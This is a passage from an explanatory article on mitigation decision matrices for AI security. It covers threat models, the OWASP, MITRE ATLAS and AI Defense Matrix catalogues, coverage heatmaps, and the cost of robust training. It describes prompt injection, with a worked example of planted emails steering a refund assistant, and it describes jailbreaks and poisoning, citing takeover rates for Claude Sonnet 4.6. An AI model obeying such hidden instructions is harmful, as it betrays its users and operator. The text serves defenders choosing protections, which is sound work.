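# Decision matrices for choosing AI robustness mitigations by threat model: how they are built and where they mislead

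## What a mitigation matrix is and how one is made

A mitigation decision matrix is a table for choosing how to defend an AI system. It lists threats to the system along one side and possible mitigations along the other. A mitigation, or control, is any measure, inside the model or around it, that lowers the chance or the harm of an attack. Each cell holds an entry for one pairing, such as a tick if the mitigation applies to the threat, a word for how well it works, or a price. Public bodies use similar tables to compare road routes and water projects. The tables are appealing in AI security because most defences stop some attacks but not others, and nearly all of them cost money, slow the system down or make it less accurate.

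People choose a defence in the hope of gaining robustness, the capacity of a system to keep working as intended while somebody tries to make it fail. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, gives the example of a system that fails on one random input in a billion, which has a better than 99.9 per cent chance of passing a million random tests. Attackers, however, search for the input that fails instead of drawing inputs at random.

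### Threat models

Calling a system robust is meaningless without specifying the attacker. A threat model does this by stating what the attacker wants, knows and can do, and people judge a defence against that statement. The division into goals, knowledge and capabilities comes from Carlini and colleagues, who treat the threat model as part of the defence itself because, without one, a claim of robustness is either unfalsifiable or trivially false. The defender could redefine the attacker after every successful attack, so that no result counted against the defence, or a critic could assume an attacker who can do anything, including rewriting the model's parameters, which would defeat any defence.

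Goals vary. Someone attacking an image classifier may want it to make any error, or to give one particular wrong label. The owner of a malware detector may worry only about malicious programs that pass as harmless.

Capabilities need a limit, and for image classifiers the limit is usually a distance. Take an original image x and an altered image x′. The attacker may use x′ only if D(x, x′) stays below ε, where D measures how far apart the two images are and ε is a small number. Under one common choice of D, no single pixel may change by more than ε. With the limit in place, robustness becomes a quantity that one could in principle compute:

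$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x':\,D(x,x')<\epsilon} L\big(f(x'),y\big)\right]$$

Here f is the classifier, y the correct label and L the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The formula averages, over all images, the loss from the most damaging alteration within the limit. Nobody can try every alteration, so testers approximate the maximum loss for each image with the best attacks they have. If those attacks are weak, the defence looks more robust than it is.

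The limit also determines what counts as breaking a defence. Suppose a defence's makers claim that it withstands alterations of up to 1.5 in straight-line distance across all the pixels together. Under the rule set out by Carlini and colleagues, an attack whose alterations are small only on some other measure does not disprove that claim, though it may show that the claim was of limited use.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes three levels of attacker knowledge. A black-box attacker can only query the model, a grey-box attacker knows some details, such as the architecture but not the learned parameters, and a white-box attacker knows everything about the model. Robustness against white-box attackers implies robustness against black-box ones, but not the reverse,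 so testing only against black-box attacks is not enough, even though they are the most practical to mount. Carlini and colleagues advise defenders to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, a principle cryptographers have followed since the nineteenth century. A defender may still keep a small secret, like an encryption key, provided that it is easy to replace and that nobody can extract it by querying the system.

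A cell that reads "robust to prompt injection" can be right for one deployment of a model and badly wrong for another. In prompt injection, a model reads material with instructions hidden in it and follows them against its user's or operator's wishes. Anthropic included tests of this in the safety evaluations of Claude Sonnet 4.6 that it published in February 2026. *The Prompt Injection Problem*, by manveerc, reports that when the model was operating a computer, automated attacks took it over 8 per cent of the time on the first attempt and 50 per cent of the time with unlimited attempts. In coding environments, the figure was 0.0 per cent for the same model in the same reasoning mode.

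Threat models are harder to write for language models than for image models. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that the neat limits of image research have no counterpart here. An altered picture of a cat has to stay recognisably a cat for the error to be of interest, which justifies limiting the distance between the altered image and the original. But a harmful answer should never appear whatever the input, so any text is a legitimate attack, and some researchers let the attacker retrain the model as well. Success is also hard to judge. Testers commonly ask a second language model whether an answer is harmful, and many such judges count every answer that is not a refusal, even a harmless one. A threat model is still necessary, but for a language model it has to state how many attempts the attacker gets and who decides whether an attempt has worked, which an image researcher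 could leave to convention.

### Classes of attack and families of mitigation

Most rows in this field's matrices fall under four classes of attack, including evasion, poisoning and jailbreaks. Evasion means changing an input so that a trained model gets it wrong. Poisoning means tampering with training data so that the trained model misbehaves. Poisoning that degrades the whole model usually shows up in ordinary accuracy figures, but Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning that affects only a few chosen inputs notoriously hard to defend against. A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce what it was trained to refuse.

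Prompt injection is easy to confuse with jailbreaking, and some authors use the terms loosely. The attacker in a jailbreak is normally the user, while prompt injection usually involves a third party who hides instructions in content the model reads, and the user is often the victim. An operator can ban a customer who keeps attempting jailbreaks, but banning customers doesn't stop a stranger who hides instructions in a web page.

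Against these attacks defenders have seven main families of mitigation, and Vassilev and colleagues give the limits of each along with its purpose.

Robust training changes the model itself. Its best-known form is adversarial training, in which developers generate attacks during training and teach the model the correct response to each. This takes a lot of computation and usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. Certified methods prove mathematically, though typically for only some inputs, that no alteration within a stated limit changes the output. Formal verification methods do not scale well to large networks.

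Input and output filters, or guardrails, are separate checks that monitor a model's inputs, internal activity or outputs and can block them. Attackers can target the filter too, and it may fail on the same inputs as the model. Access and permission limits restrict the data a model can reach and the actions it can take, on the assumption that it will eventually misbehave. Rate limits cap the number of queries, so how much they help depends on how many an attacker needs. Recent black-box evasion attacks typically need fewer than 1,000.

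Data controls include removing suspicious training examples and checking that downloaded data matches what its publisher released. They work better against crude poisoning than stealthy poisoning. Monitoring means logging use, spotting attacks and responding to them, for instance by closing an account.

### Building the table

The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) is a manual for British civil servants on using tables to weigh several aims at once. It isn't about AI, but the same steps apply to a mitigation matrix with one change. The standard table has a row for each option and a column for each criterion. A mitigation matrix splits the "effectiveness" criterion into one column per threat, because a defence can be excellent against one threat and useless against another.

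The first step in making a matrix is to describe the system and its assets: what the model reads, what it can do, and what would cause harm if it went wrong. Skipping this step produces a table about AI in general. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) shows how much the system matters. It covers ten applications and marks which of its proposed system designs suit each. It marks three designs for an email and calendar assistant and two entirely different ones for a customer-service chatbot.

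The threats come next, as rows. "Prompt injection" alone is too short for a row, for the reasons given above, and recent surveys of language-model security describe threats in more detail. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) lists each threat's goal, class, target and attack strategy, along with the attacker's knowledge, the form of interaction with the model and the affected use case. For agents, meaning models that take actions through software tools, *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) sorts attackers by knowledge, goal, position and persistence. Position is whether the attacker is an outsider who can only plant content, a malicious user with legitimate access, or someone who has compromised a supplier. Persistence is whether the attack is a single interaction or a sustained campaign. The 8 and 50 per cent figures for Claude differ only in persistence.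 Even small omissions from a row do damage. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2023) gives the example of how many tokens, or word fragments, an attacker may alter, which can shift results considerably from one paper to another.

The next step is to list the mitigations, which form the columns. The Government Analysis Function asks analysts to decide early whether they are choosing one option or a portfolio. Defenders are nearly always choosing a portfolio, so they seldom need to find the single best column.

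The next step is to choose the criteria, and five cover most needs. Effectiveness, where it has been measured, is given as the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that achieve their aim with the defences in place. Cost and overhead covers money and staff, plus the extra delay, computation or memory that a defence adds. Scalability is how protection, cost and overhead change as traffic or the model grows. The effect on ordinary users is usually measured by the false positive rate, the share of harmless requests that a defence blocks. Strength of evidence describes what the ratings are based on. A test with adaptive attacks, which their designers adjust to get past the defence, counts for much more than a test with a fixed set of attacks. Each criterion should have a scale with at least its best and worst points described, because otherwise two people who enter "moderate cost"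 may have different sums in mind.

The Government Analysis Function recommends filling the cells with objective data where it exists and the judgement of subject experts where it does not. It also recommends keeping the people whose preferences will decide the matter out of this step. The matrix should distinguish mitigations that do not work from those nobody has tried, rather than leaving both cells blank.

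Analysts then combine the scores across criteria. The least controversial way to start is a check for dominance: if one option is at least as good as another on every criterion and better on some, analysts can drop the other. In the British manual's worked example, a choice among six options for a crisis-response and training centre, two options fail this check. Analysts should not drop them yet, however, because the manual analyses cost separately, and a dominated option may be much cheaper. Analysts can also set minimum standards, so that a very high score on one criterion cannot make up for a very poor one on another. They can weight the criteria and add up the scores, but only if they derive the weights from the gap between the best and worst options on each criterion. A supplement to the UK Treasury's appraisal rules, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic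 cases*, rejects "simple scoring and weighting" as lacking transparency and objectivity.

The last step is to decide. Before accepting the top-scoring option, analysts vary the weights and the uncertain scores to see whether the preferred choice changes. If it does, the decision depends on those weights or scores, and they are the ones worth spending money to check.

### Four kinds of cell

The valid uses of a finished matrix depend on what its cells contain. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, the psychologist Stevens (1946) sorted measurements into four scales by how far the numbers can be changed without losing what they record, a test that also works well on mitigation matrices.

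A mark for "applies" only sorts pairings of mitigation and threat into classes. Stevens calls this a nominal scale, which lets one count cases and find the most common class. A mitigation with six ticks applies to six threats, but it does not necessarily give twice the protection of one with three.

Words such as "low", "medium" and "high" have an order, so they permit a ranking and a median but not, strictly, an average. Suppose that defence A rates high against one threat and low against another, while defence B rates medium against both. If the words are coded as 1, 2 and 3, both defences average 2. If they are coded as 1, 2 and 10, which keeps the same order, A averages 5.5 and B averages 2. With 1, 9 and 10, A still averages 5.5 but B averages 9. The words give no reason to prefer one coding over another, so the result depends on which numbers someone picks. Multiplying a likelihood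 word by a severity word has the same problem. Stevens conceded that averages of ordinal data often lead to fruitful results. The size of the error depends on how unequal the steps between the words are, which usually nobody knows for "low" and "high" in a security table.

Preference scores from 0 to 100, like those in the British manual, are on an interval scale, one level above ordinal. They can be compared by difference but not by ratio, because zero marks only the worst level under consideration.

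A measured rate has a true zero, so ratios between rates are meaningful. An attack success rate of 8 per cent is twice one of 4 per cent, and means about 80 expected successes in 1,000 comparable attempts. Multiplying rates together can mislead, however. If one filter misses a tenth of attacks and a second also misses a tenth, the pair misses a hundredth only if their failures are independent. The Claude figures show how far off an assumption of independence can be. If each attempt independently had an 8 per cent chance of success, the probability of at least one success in nine attempts would be 1 − 0.92⁹, or about 53 per cent, and unlimited attempts would almost surely succeed at least once. The reported figure for unlimited attempts is 50 per cent, presumably because attacks succeed quickly in some test scenarios and keep failing in others.

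An entry given as a sum of money can be used in every way a rate can, and it can also be added across threats and compared with the price of the defence. The usual entry is the expected loss, which is the probability of a harmful event multiplied by its average cost. This figure is reliable if both inputs are. A breach with a 2 per cent chance per year and an average cost of $500,000 has an expected loss of $10,000 a year, so a control that halves the probability is worth up to $5,000 a year.

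### A worked example: an assistant that reads email

A hypothetical retailer uses a language model as a customer-service assistant that reads incoming email, looks up orders, sends replies and issues small refunds. The retailer retrains the model every few months on past correspondence. The assets are the customer records, the refund money and customers' trust in the replies. Anyone can email the assistant, and no attacker has inside knowledge of the model, so every row of the matrix assumes black-box access.

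Three threats are enough for this example. In the prompt injection row, an outsider wants another customer's record or an undeserved refund. In the jailbreak row, a customer wants the assistant to write something offensive under the retailer's name. In the poisoning row, someone plants emails in the archive over several months so that the retrained assistant gives other customers false answers about their rights.

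The retailer is considering four mitigations: a filter on emails and replies; permission limits that let the assistant open only the sender's own record and require a member of staff to approve each refund; a rate limit for each sender; and screening of the archive before retraining. The entries are illustrative judgements on a four-step scale: "none", "weak", "partial" and "strong".

| | Filter on emails and replies | Permission limits | Rate limit per sender | Screening of training data |
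|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Partial | Strong | Weak | None |
| Jailbreak | Partial | None | Weak | None |
| Poisoning | Weak | Weak | Weak | Partial |
| Effect on ordinary customers | Some harmless emails blocked | Refunds take longer | Hardly any | None |
| Cost | Medium | High, and grows with every refund | Low | Medium, at each retraining |

Permission limits are the only mitigation rated "strong". They get this rating against hidden instructions because they work even if nobody recognises the attack. The assistant cannot open a stranger's record whatever an email contains, and a person checks each refund before it is paid. The limits do nothing about a jailbreak, because the harm is in the text of the reply, and they are weak against poisoning because staff check the refunds and not the answers. The filter may catch hidden instructions in incoming emails and offensive text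 in replies, but it misses some of both, and it will probably miss a planted email that looks like any other complaint. A rate limit slows down a customer who keeps trying, but it helps little where one email may be enough or the sender can open a new address. Screening happens only at retraining, so it has no effect on hidden instructions or jailbreaks. It removes planted emails that look unusual but misses carefully written ones.

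The filter is better than the rate limit against prompt injection and jailbreaks, and no worse against poisoning. The rate limit's strengths are in the bottom two rows, since it costs little and hardly bothers anyone. Choosing the best entry in each threat row, the retailer would take permission limits for prompt injection, the filter for jailbreaks and screening for poisoning. It would probably add the rate limit as well because it is cheap.

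## Public catalogues: the OWASP AI Exchange, MITRE ATLAS and the AI Defense Matrix

The retailer made up its own rows and columns, but it could have started from a public catalogue, which lists more threats and controls than one company is likely to think of. The OWASP AI Exchange is organized around threats, MITRE ATLAS around the steps of an attack, and the AI Defense Matrix around the things a company has to defend. All three help a reader find controls relevant to a threat, but people often misread them as measures of how well those controls work.

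### The OWASP AI Exchange

OWASP is a non-profit that publishes free guidance on software security. Rob van der Veer, a specialist in security standards, founded its AI Exchange in 2022, and the Exchange now has more than 170 authors. OWASP's *AI Security Overview* describes the Exchange as over 300 pages of advice on every kind of AI system, including rule-based ones. The group has also contributed 70 pages to a draft European standard for AI cybersecurity.

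The Exchange has two main tables. The AI security matrix has 18 rows, each giving an asset and the kind of damage to it, the attacker's point of entry, and the name of the threat. It lists no controls. Seven rows concern the integrity of the model's behaviour: direct and indirect prompt injection, evasion, and four forms of poisoning. The "periodic table" has a similar layout and adds the controls for each threat, from a set of more than 50. General governance controls apply to every threat.

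A coarser table matches seven broad areas of risk with groups of controls. Its row for manipulated model behaviour lists 11 controls, from oversight to adversarial training. A reader worried about hidden instructions in emails therefore gets the same list as one worried about altered images.

OWASP expects organizations to adopt only part of the list. Its selection procedure begins with questions about the system, and the answers determine which threats apply. The retailer's email assistant is a generative model that reads messages from strangers, so indirect prompt injection applies. The retailer retrains the model itself, so data poisoning applies too. The assistant can issue refunds, which increases the damage either attack could do. Because the old emails used for retraining contain personal data, the retailer also has to consider whether the model could leak them, a threat missing from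 its table.

A threat that applies in theory may still not matter. OWASP gives the example of an AI agent that is susceptible to indirect prompt injection but whose owner worries only about leaks of company data. If the system has no way to send data to an attacker, the owner can leave the risk untreated. This reasoning is based on what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": attacker-controlled data reaches the model, the model can reach sensitive data, and the system can send data out. The retailer's assistant meets all three conditions. The third needs careful checking in any system, because OWASP counts text or images displayed in a browser as a possible way to send data out, even if the system cannot send email.

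The user then estimates the likelihood and impact of each remaining threat and chooses a treatment. Mitigation means adding controls. Transfer means moving the risk to someone else, such as an insurer. OWASP also mentions transfer learning here, although that is a way of reusing a trained model and does not transfer risk. Avoidance means changing the plan, such as by leaving AI out of a sensitive task, and acceptance means bearing the possible loss.

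Next, the user decides who has to act. By default, the organisation that builds and deploys the system is responsible. If a supplier hosts the model, the two share the work and should agree on who does what. For example, a supplier can train its model to resist hidden instructions, but only the retailer can decide which customer records the assistant may open. If a supplier will not explain how it handles a threat, OWASP says the customer can accept the risk, add its own mitigations, or do without the supplier.

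The user selects controls only after all these steps. OWASP advises weighing each control's cost against its effectiveness and the seriousness of the risk, starting with the highest risks and the cheapest fixes. This is sensible, but the user has to find the costs and effectiveness elsewhere. OWASP warns in general terms that many controls are expensive and that changes to a model's training can have unintended side effects. Many controls also have settings, such as a detector's alarm threshold, which OWASP recommends choosing by testing. The process ends when the organisation can accept the remaining risk.

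### MITRE ATLAS

MITRE is a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. Security teams know it best for ATT&CK, a catalogue of the methods attackers use against ordinary computer systems. ATLAS is the equivalent catalogue for AI systems. MITRE started it with Microsoft in 2020 under a different name.

The columns of MITRE ATLAS are tactics, the attacker's goals at each stage, and each column lists techniques for achieving that goal. CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* explains that 14 of the 16 tactics come from ATT&CK, since an intruder moving through a company's network towards an AI system behaves much like any other intruder. The two new tactics are AI Model Access, which covers everything from querying a public service to holding the model's weights, and AI Attack Staging, which covers preparations such as building a copy of the model to practise on. ATLAS lists mitigations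 as separate entries and links each one to the techniques it may help against, with a sentence on how.

ATLAS is growing quickly. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques, 26 mitigations and 33 case studies for version 5.0.0 of the data. CyberDefenders counted 16 tactics, about 101 techniques (about 170 with sub-techniques) and 57 case studies in the release of 27 May 2026. LatticeFlow's *MITRE / ATLAS* gives 32 mitigations for version 5.4.0, which came between those two releases. MITRE has since moved to monthly releases (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026, *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*), so any count needs a release number.

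Version 5.0.0 also introduced a field called "technique maturity", which grades the evidence that an attack is used. It has three levels:

- **Feasible:** the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- **Demonstrated:** it has worked in a demonstration on a realistic AI system, or in an exercise by a red team, meaning testers who play the attacker.
- **Realized:** a real attacker has used it in a real incident.

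Users can now filter the ATLAS matrix by these grades. This helps them set priorities, because a list of a hundred techniques otherwise mixes attacks seen only in the laboratory with attacks that criminals already use. But the scale is ordinal, and a single incident anywhere is enough for the top grade, "realized". A technique with that grade may still be rare, especially against systems like the reader's own.

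The grades also depend on somebody noticing an attack and reporting it. Well-made poisoning is hard to notice, so it may stay at "feasible" after attackers have started using it. A company that filters for "realized" sees only reported attacks, which could mislead it about stealthy ones. The grade also describes only the technique, so a technique with excellent evidence may be linked to mitigations that nobody has tested against it.

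### The AI Defense Matrix

*The AI Defense Matrix*, the newest of the three catalogues, is by Lenny Zeltser, a security executive, and Sounil Yu, who earlier made a similar grid for ordinary computer security called the Cyber Defense Matrix. It has 48 cells, which cross eight classes of AI asset with the six functions of the NIST Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, a general guide to organising security from the US standards institute. The functions are Govern (policy and ownership), Identify (knowing what there is to defend), Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover.

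In *Making Sense of Security for AI*, Zeltser now calls the eight rows AI-workload platforms, AI coding and orchestration tools, AI-generated code, AI traffic, the AI model, training data, runtime AI data and AI agent identities. In the May 2026 version, the orchestration row did not yet mention coding tools and the traffic row was called "AI Gateways and Routers". Runtime AI data means whatever the model reads or stores in use, including prompts, retrieved documents and an agent's memory.

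Each cell names a kind of control, an objective or a type of tool. For example, the cell in the training data row under Recover lists restoring the dataset from clean copies and retraining the model. A few cells list only ordinary measures, such as generic network failover, so even a filled cell may mean that AI systems need no special control there.

An asset gets its own row only if defending it takes AI-specific measures, and two assets share a row if the same team defends them with the same tools. This makes the matrix good for assigning ownership but less good for separating attackers. For example, the AI model row includes both a model that a company runs itself and one that it rents from a provider. An intruder on the company's servers could copy the weights of the company's own model and become a white-box attacker, but the rented model's weights are on someone else's servers.

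Zeltser and Yu suggest that security teams go through every cell, starting with Govern, and mark each one as covered, partial or absent. This gives the team a list of gaps to close according to its priorities.

### One threat in three places

Indirect prompt injection is easiest to find in the OWASP matrix, where it has its own row under the integrity of model behaviour. ATLAS includes it as one form of the technique LLM Prompt Injection, alongside direct and triggered forms. PromptRiskDB, a third-party copy of the ATLAS entries, lists the technique under the Execution tactic with the grade "realized" and includes guardrails and prompt logging among the mitigations. The AI Defense Matrix does not list threats in its rows, so users have to work out which assets the attack passes through.

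| | Where the threat appears | Some of the controls listed | What the user must still decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP AI Exchange | Its own row | Filters on input and output, separation of untrusted input, least privilege, oversight | Whether an attack would do real harm, who acts, which controls are worth their cost |
| MITRE ATLAS | One form of LLM Prompt Injection | Guardrails, logging | Whether the company's systems are exposed, which guardrail to use and how strict to make it |
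| AI Defense Matrix | Mainly runtime AI data and orchestration tools | Prompt-injection defence, cleaning of retrieved documents, testing, ending the session | Which cells matter for this system, and what counts as covered |

The most useful advice about this threat is in OWASP's overview of AI agents, not in any of the tables. OWASP advises assuming that prompt injection can still succeed despite the model's training and the filters, and therefore limiting the damage a manipulated model can do. That would rank the retailer's permission limits above its filter, as the retailer's own table did, whereas a list of controls includes both without ranking them.

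The AI Defense Matrix can even lead a reader away from permission limits. Zeltser and Yu's cross-maps assign attacks from ATLAS and several OWASP lists to the matrix's rows, and they list prompt injection under runtime AI data and orchestration tools. The control closest to the retailer's permission limits is "capability scoping", which restricts what an agent may do. It is in the row for agent identities, where the cross-maps mention unauthorised actions but don't name prompt injection. Someone who looked up prompt injection and read only the rows listed for it would find filters, tests and plugin restrictions, but could miss the limits on the agent itself.

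The catalogues also differ somewhat in vocabulary. The OWASP Exchange classes what the retailer calls a jailbreak as direct prompt injection, while ATLAS has a separate technique for jailbreaks. Entry numbers also go out of date. In the May 2026 cross-maps, entry 6 of OWASP's separate top-ten list for language models is excessive agency, where a model has more power to act than it should. OWASP's 2026 edition has moved excessive agency to number 3 and given number 6 to unbounded consumption, so a reader who matched the two lists by number would find the wrong threat.

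### What a filled cell leaves out

A filled cell in any of these catalogues means that a control is relevant to a threat or an asset, which makes it a nominal entry in Stevens's terms. It does not show how much the control helps, which attackers it helps against, or what it costs.

The ATLAS entry for prompt injection counts logging and guardrails as one mitigation each. Logging can help someone discover that an unsafe prompt reached the model, perhaps after the damage is done, while a guardrail may block the prompt before it gets there. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was much easier to take over when operating a computer than in coding environments, but a company could list the model's safety training as a control in both settings, and the two cells of its matrix would look identical. ATLAS describes levels of attacker access as a stage of the attack, but it doesn't list which levels each mitigation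 applies to.

The categories don't show cost either. "Oversight" covers both having staff approve every refund and using an automatic rule to block refunds above a fixed sum. Staff approval costs more in wages with every refund, while the rule costs almost nothing once written.

Counting filled cells makes matters worse. On a plain reading, each of the retailer's four mitigations fills one cell of the AI Defense Matrix:

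| Mitigation | Cell it fills | Retailer's rating against prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Filter on emails and replies | Runtime AI data, Protect | Partial |
| Permission limits | AI agent identities, Protect | Strong |
| Rate limit per sender | AI traffic, Protect | Weak |
| Screening of training data | Training data, Detect | None |

The retailer covers 4 of 48 cells, and dropping either the rate limit or permission limits would reduce that to 3. The count doesn't reflect the difference in risk. Dropping the rate limit would make hidden instructions hardly more dangerous, but permission limits are the retailer's only strong defence against them. Without those limits, a planted email might get the assistant to open a stranger's record.

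Percentages can also mislead because the catalogue keeps changing. Suppose a company had a mitigation in place for 33 of the 66 techniques in ATLAS 5.0.0, or 50 per cent. If it changed nothing and its mitigations applied to none of the newer techniques, the figure would have fallen to about 33 per cent by May 2026, even though its defences were as good as before.

### How coverage comes to be read as protection

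Security teams have made this mistake with ATT&CK for years. They often colour its techniques green where they have a detection rule and red where they have none, and show the resulting heatmap to management. In *Beyond the Heatmap*, written for MITRE's own Center for Threat-Informed Defense, Feffer (2026) asks what "covered" means on such a map. A rule may be labelled with a technique without reliably detecting it, or may catch one way of performing it and miss the rest. The data the rule uses may also be too limited to distinguish an attack from normal activity.

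The Center therefore also proposes measuring implementation coverage, which is how many ways of performing a technique the rules can catch, and detection quality, which is how well they catch them. If a technique can be performed in five ways and a team's only rule catches one, the heatmap shows the technique as green even though the other four ways go undetected.

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Putting Detection Coverage to the Test* examined 144 existing detection rules for Windows security logs, written in the open Sigma format, and found that their ATT&CK labels alone did not show the depth or quality of detection. The Center's *Blog Posts* also describe a case study of Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government links to China, in which high technique coverage hid gaps in implementation coverage and weaknesses in the robustness and precision of the Windows detections.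 These findings carry more weight because MITRE maintains ATT&CK and has no obvious interest in criticizing how people use it.

Practitioners report cruder failures. A practitioner with almost 20 years in the field, writing for SANS, a security training organisation, describes an analyst searching web proxy logs for file hashes. The software was running and data was coming in, but the search could never have found anything because those logs do not contain file hashes. Ray's *Your ATT&CK Heatmap Is Counting Rules, Not Coverage* examines the public rules behind vendors' mostly green heatmaps and finds them concentrated in three tactics, with very few for discovery, lateral movement or collection. This blog post is weaker evidence than the Center's studies, but it is consistent with their findings.

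This evidence covers the detection of ordinary attacks, mostly on Windows, so it does not show how large the gap is for AI. There is reason to expect the same gap, because a guardrail, like a detection rule, may catch one wording of an attack and miss another. OWASP adds that security measures for AI often cannot reach the standard people are used to from other software, partly because language models take instructions in ordinary language, which has no fixed form to check.

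Commercial use adds pressure in the same direction. Zeltser and Yu offer their matrix to defenders and also to vendors, who can use it to position products. They ask vendors to map their capabilities to particular cells instead of claiming the whole grid, and to treat thinly covered cells as openings for new products. Asking for precision is good, but a vendor gains from every extra cell it can claim, and a buyer who uses the same grid to look for gaps may accept the claim as proof that a gap is closed.

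Zeltser's companion catalogue lists 239 products, only 16 of which cover just one cell. Vendors claim that almost half of the products protect runtime AI data, the cell that contains prompt-injection defence, while more than a quarter of the 48 cells have no product at all. Nine products cover any part of Respond for AI assets and two cover Recover, which Zeltser attributes to those functions depending more on people than on technology. A large number of products in a cell therefore shows that vendors have something to sell there, but not that the cell is the best defended.

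In a guide for buyers, Zeltser adds that about a third of the coverage claims are "secondary" or "adjacent", meaning they lie outside the product's central purpose. Zeltser advises buyers to ask what a product was originally built to do, and to test a few candidates in their own environment because similar products differ more in use than in demonstrations.

### What the catalogues are good for

The makers of these catalogues can fairly reply to most of this that they never offered them as measurements. OWASP aims for completeness in the Exchange, whereas it says its own top-ten list is for quick awareness. It tells readers that the relevance of each threat depends on their system and that a risk analysis should decide. One of its authors reports many cases of protections against threats that effectively did not matter, which happens when people skip that analysis. Zeltser likewise tells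 security teams to use their list of gaps alongside an understanding of their business.

Public catalogues can help a company find threats it has missed. The OWASP questions revealed a threat to the retailer's training data that its own table had left out, and scoring the existing rows more carefully would not have revealed it. A common vocabulary also helps, though it is imperfect. Thoughtworks' *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) reports that without one, teams often overlook security risks or reduce them to a box-ticking exercise. The biggest gain from the AI Defense Matrix may be clear ownership. When an important cell has no product, Zeltser recommends devising a process and naming the person responsible for it, which a company can do without knowing any success rates.

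The reply is weaker on how people will use the tables. In the gap analysis, teams mark each cell "covered", "partial" or "absent", but there is no test for "covered". SANS describes the exercise as asking whether anything in the security programme "lives there", so a filter that someone bought and never adjusted would count as covered. An absent mark is much more reliable, since a team that can find no control for a cell almost certainly has none, though it may still need no action if the threat does not matter to that system.

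A company can turn a catalogue into a decision matrix by replacing its ticks with evidence, at least for the few threats that remain after the risk analysis. *Automating Generative AI Guidelines* (Wilson, 2025) shows one way to start with a single ATLAS mitigation, the guidelines that steer a generative model's behaviour. It uses automated tests during development to evaluate how well they work against prompt injection. OWASP recommends recording the data, threat model, model version and configuration with every test result, because a change to the model, a prompt or a threshold can invalidate earlier evidence.

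## A grid of attack types and attacker knowledge: when is a robust model worth its cost?

A public catalogue can show that adversarial training is a relevant control for manipulated inputs, but not whether it is worth its cost. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris argue that for most companies it is not. They posted the paper in 2023 and published a revised version in 2025 at AIES, a conference on AI and ethics. The paper centres on a three-by-three grid of attack types and levels of attacker knowledge, with a verdict in each cell. A small cost model supports the verdicts.

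Robust training can take 100 to over 1,000 times the usual computation. It also tends to lower accuracy, because the model stops using weak statistical clues that help on ordinary inputs but are easy to exploit. In a 2020 survey that Raff and colleagues cite, only 6 of 28 companies were ready to assign staff to building robust models.

### The nine verdicts

The grid has rows for poisoning, evasion and inversion. Inversion means extracting information from a model about its training data or the model itself, and an attacker who extracts enough can build a copy of the model. In the table, p is the share of all predictions that are attacks.

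| | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Unrealistic (p about 0) | Unrealistic (p about 0) | Impractical (p about 0) |
| Inversion and model theft | Solvable (p low) | Solvable (p low) | Impractical (p about 0) |
| Evasion | Realistic (p low) | Realistic (p medium) | Impractical (p about 0) |

Raff and colleagues consider a robust model an important defence only in the "realistic" cells, where attacks have a reasonable chance of success and a measurable effect. "Unrealistic" attacks are unlikely unless the defender is negligent. "Impractical" attacks require so much information that they take too many resources to carry out. "Solvable" attacks do happen, but defenders already have other tools that work well against them.

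Every cell in the white-box column has the same verdict because someone who knows everything about a model usually has an easier way to do harm. An intruder who could secretly alter a hospital scan to fool a diagnostic model could more easily change the patient's record. Grey-box attacks succeed less often than laboratory results suggest. In one realistic test, they succeeded at most 33 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent for white-box attacks.

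Evasion is realistic because an attacker only needs to send queries and see the answers. Inversion requires no more than that, but Raff and colleagues recommend protecting against leaks of training data with differential privacy, which adds randomness so that the output reveals provably little about any one person's record. The US Census Bureau, Google and Microsoft have all used it. Raff and colleagues dismiss model theft because building a model would be easier than stealing one, and the stolen copy would never be better than the original. They dismiss poisoning because it is often ineffective and is a poor use of an attacker's time if it means altering a lot of data.

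### How much accuracy is robustness worth?

The cost model compares the average cost of errors per prediction with and without robust training. A is the accuracy of the ordinary model and z is the accuracy lost by making it robust. An ordinary error costs c_n, and an error on an attacker's input costs c_a. The two models cost the same when

$$c_n(1-p)(1-A) + c_a p = c_n(1-p)(1-A+z) + c_a p(1-A+z)$$

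The left side is the ordinary model. It makes its usual errors on honest inputs, and every attack on it succeeds. The right side is the robust model, which makes slightly more errors on honest inputs but errs no more often under attack than otherwise. Subtracting the common terms leaves c_a·p·(A − z) = c_n·(1 − p)·z, so the gain from resisting attacks equals the loss on everyone else. Solving for z gives the largest accuracy loss worth accepting:

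$$z = \frac{c_a\,p\,A}{c_n(1-p) + c_a\,p}$$

Suppose a model is 95 per cent accurate and 1 per cent of its inputs are attacks. If both kinds of error cost the same, the acceptable loss of accuracy, z, is 0.95 percentage points, so the robust model has to be at least 94.05 per cent accurate. If an attacker's success costs ten times as much as an ordinary error, z rises to 8.7 points, and at a hundred times as much it rises to 47.7. In that last case, the equation would have a company accept a model that is wrong more than half the time. The company would probably do better to switch the model off and have people make the decisions, but the equation leaves out that option.

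The second equation lacks a factor of z beside c_n, and the third, which adds the cost of training, has a minus sign that should be a plus. These are probably typing errors, because the equal-cost results that follow are correct. A more serious mistake is the remark that robustness is most worthwhile when the ordinary model is least accurate. In the first equation, the gain from resisting attacks is c_a·p·(A − z), which grows with accuracy because an attack can only spoil predictions that would otherwise have been right.

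Training costs have to be spread over the predictions that the model makes before its next retraining. If the extra cost per prediction is d, the acceptable loss becomes

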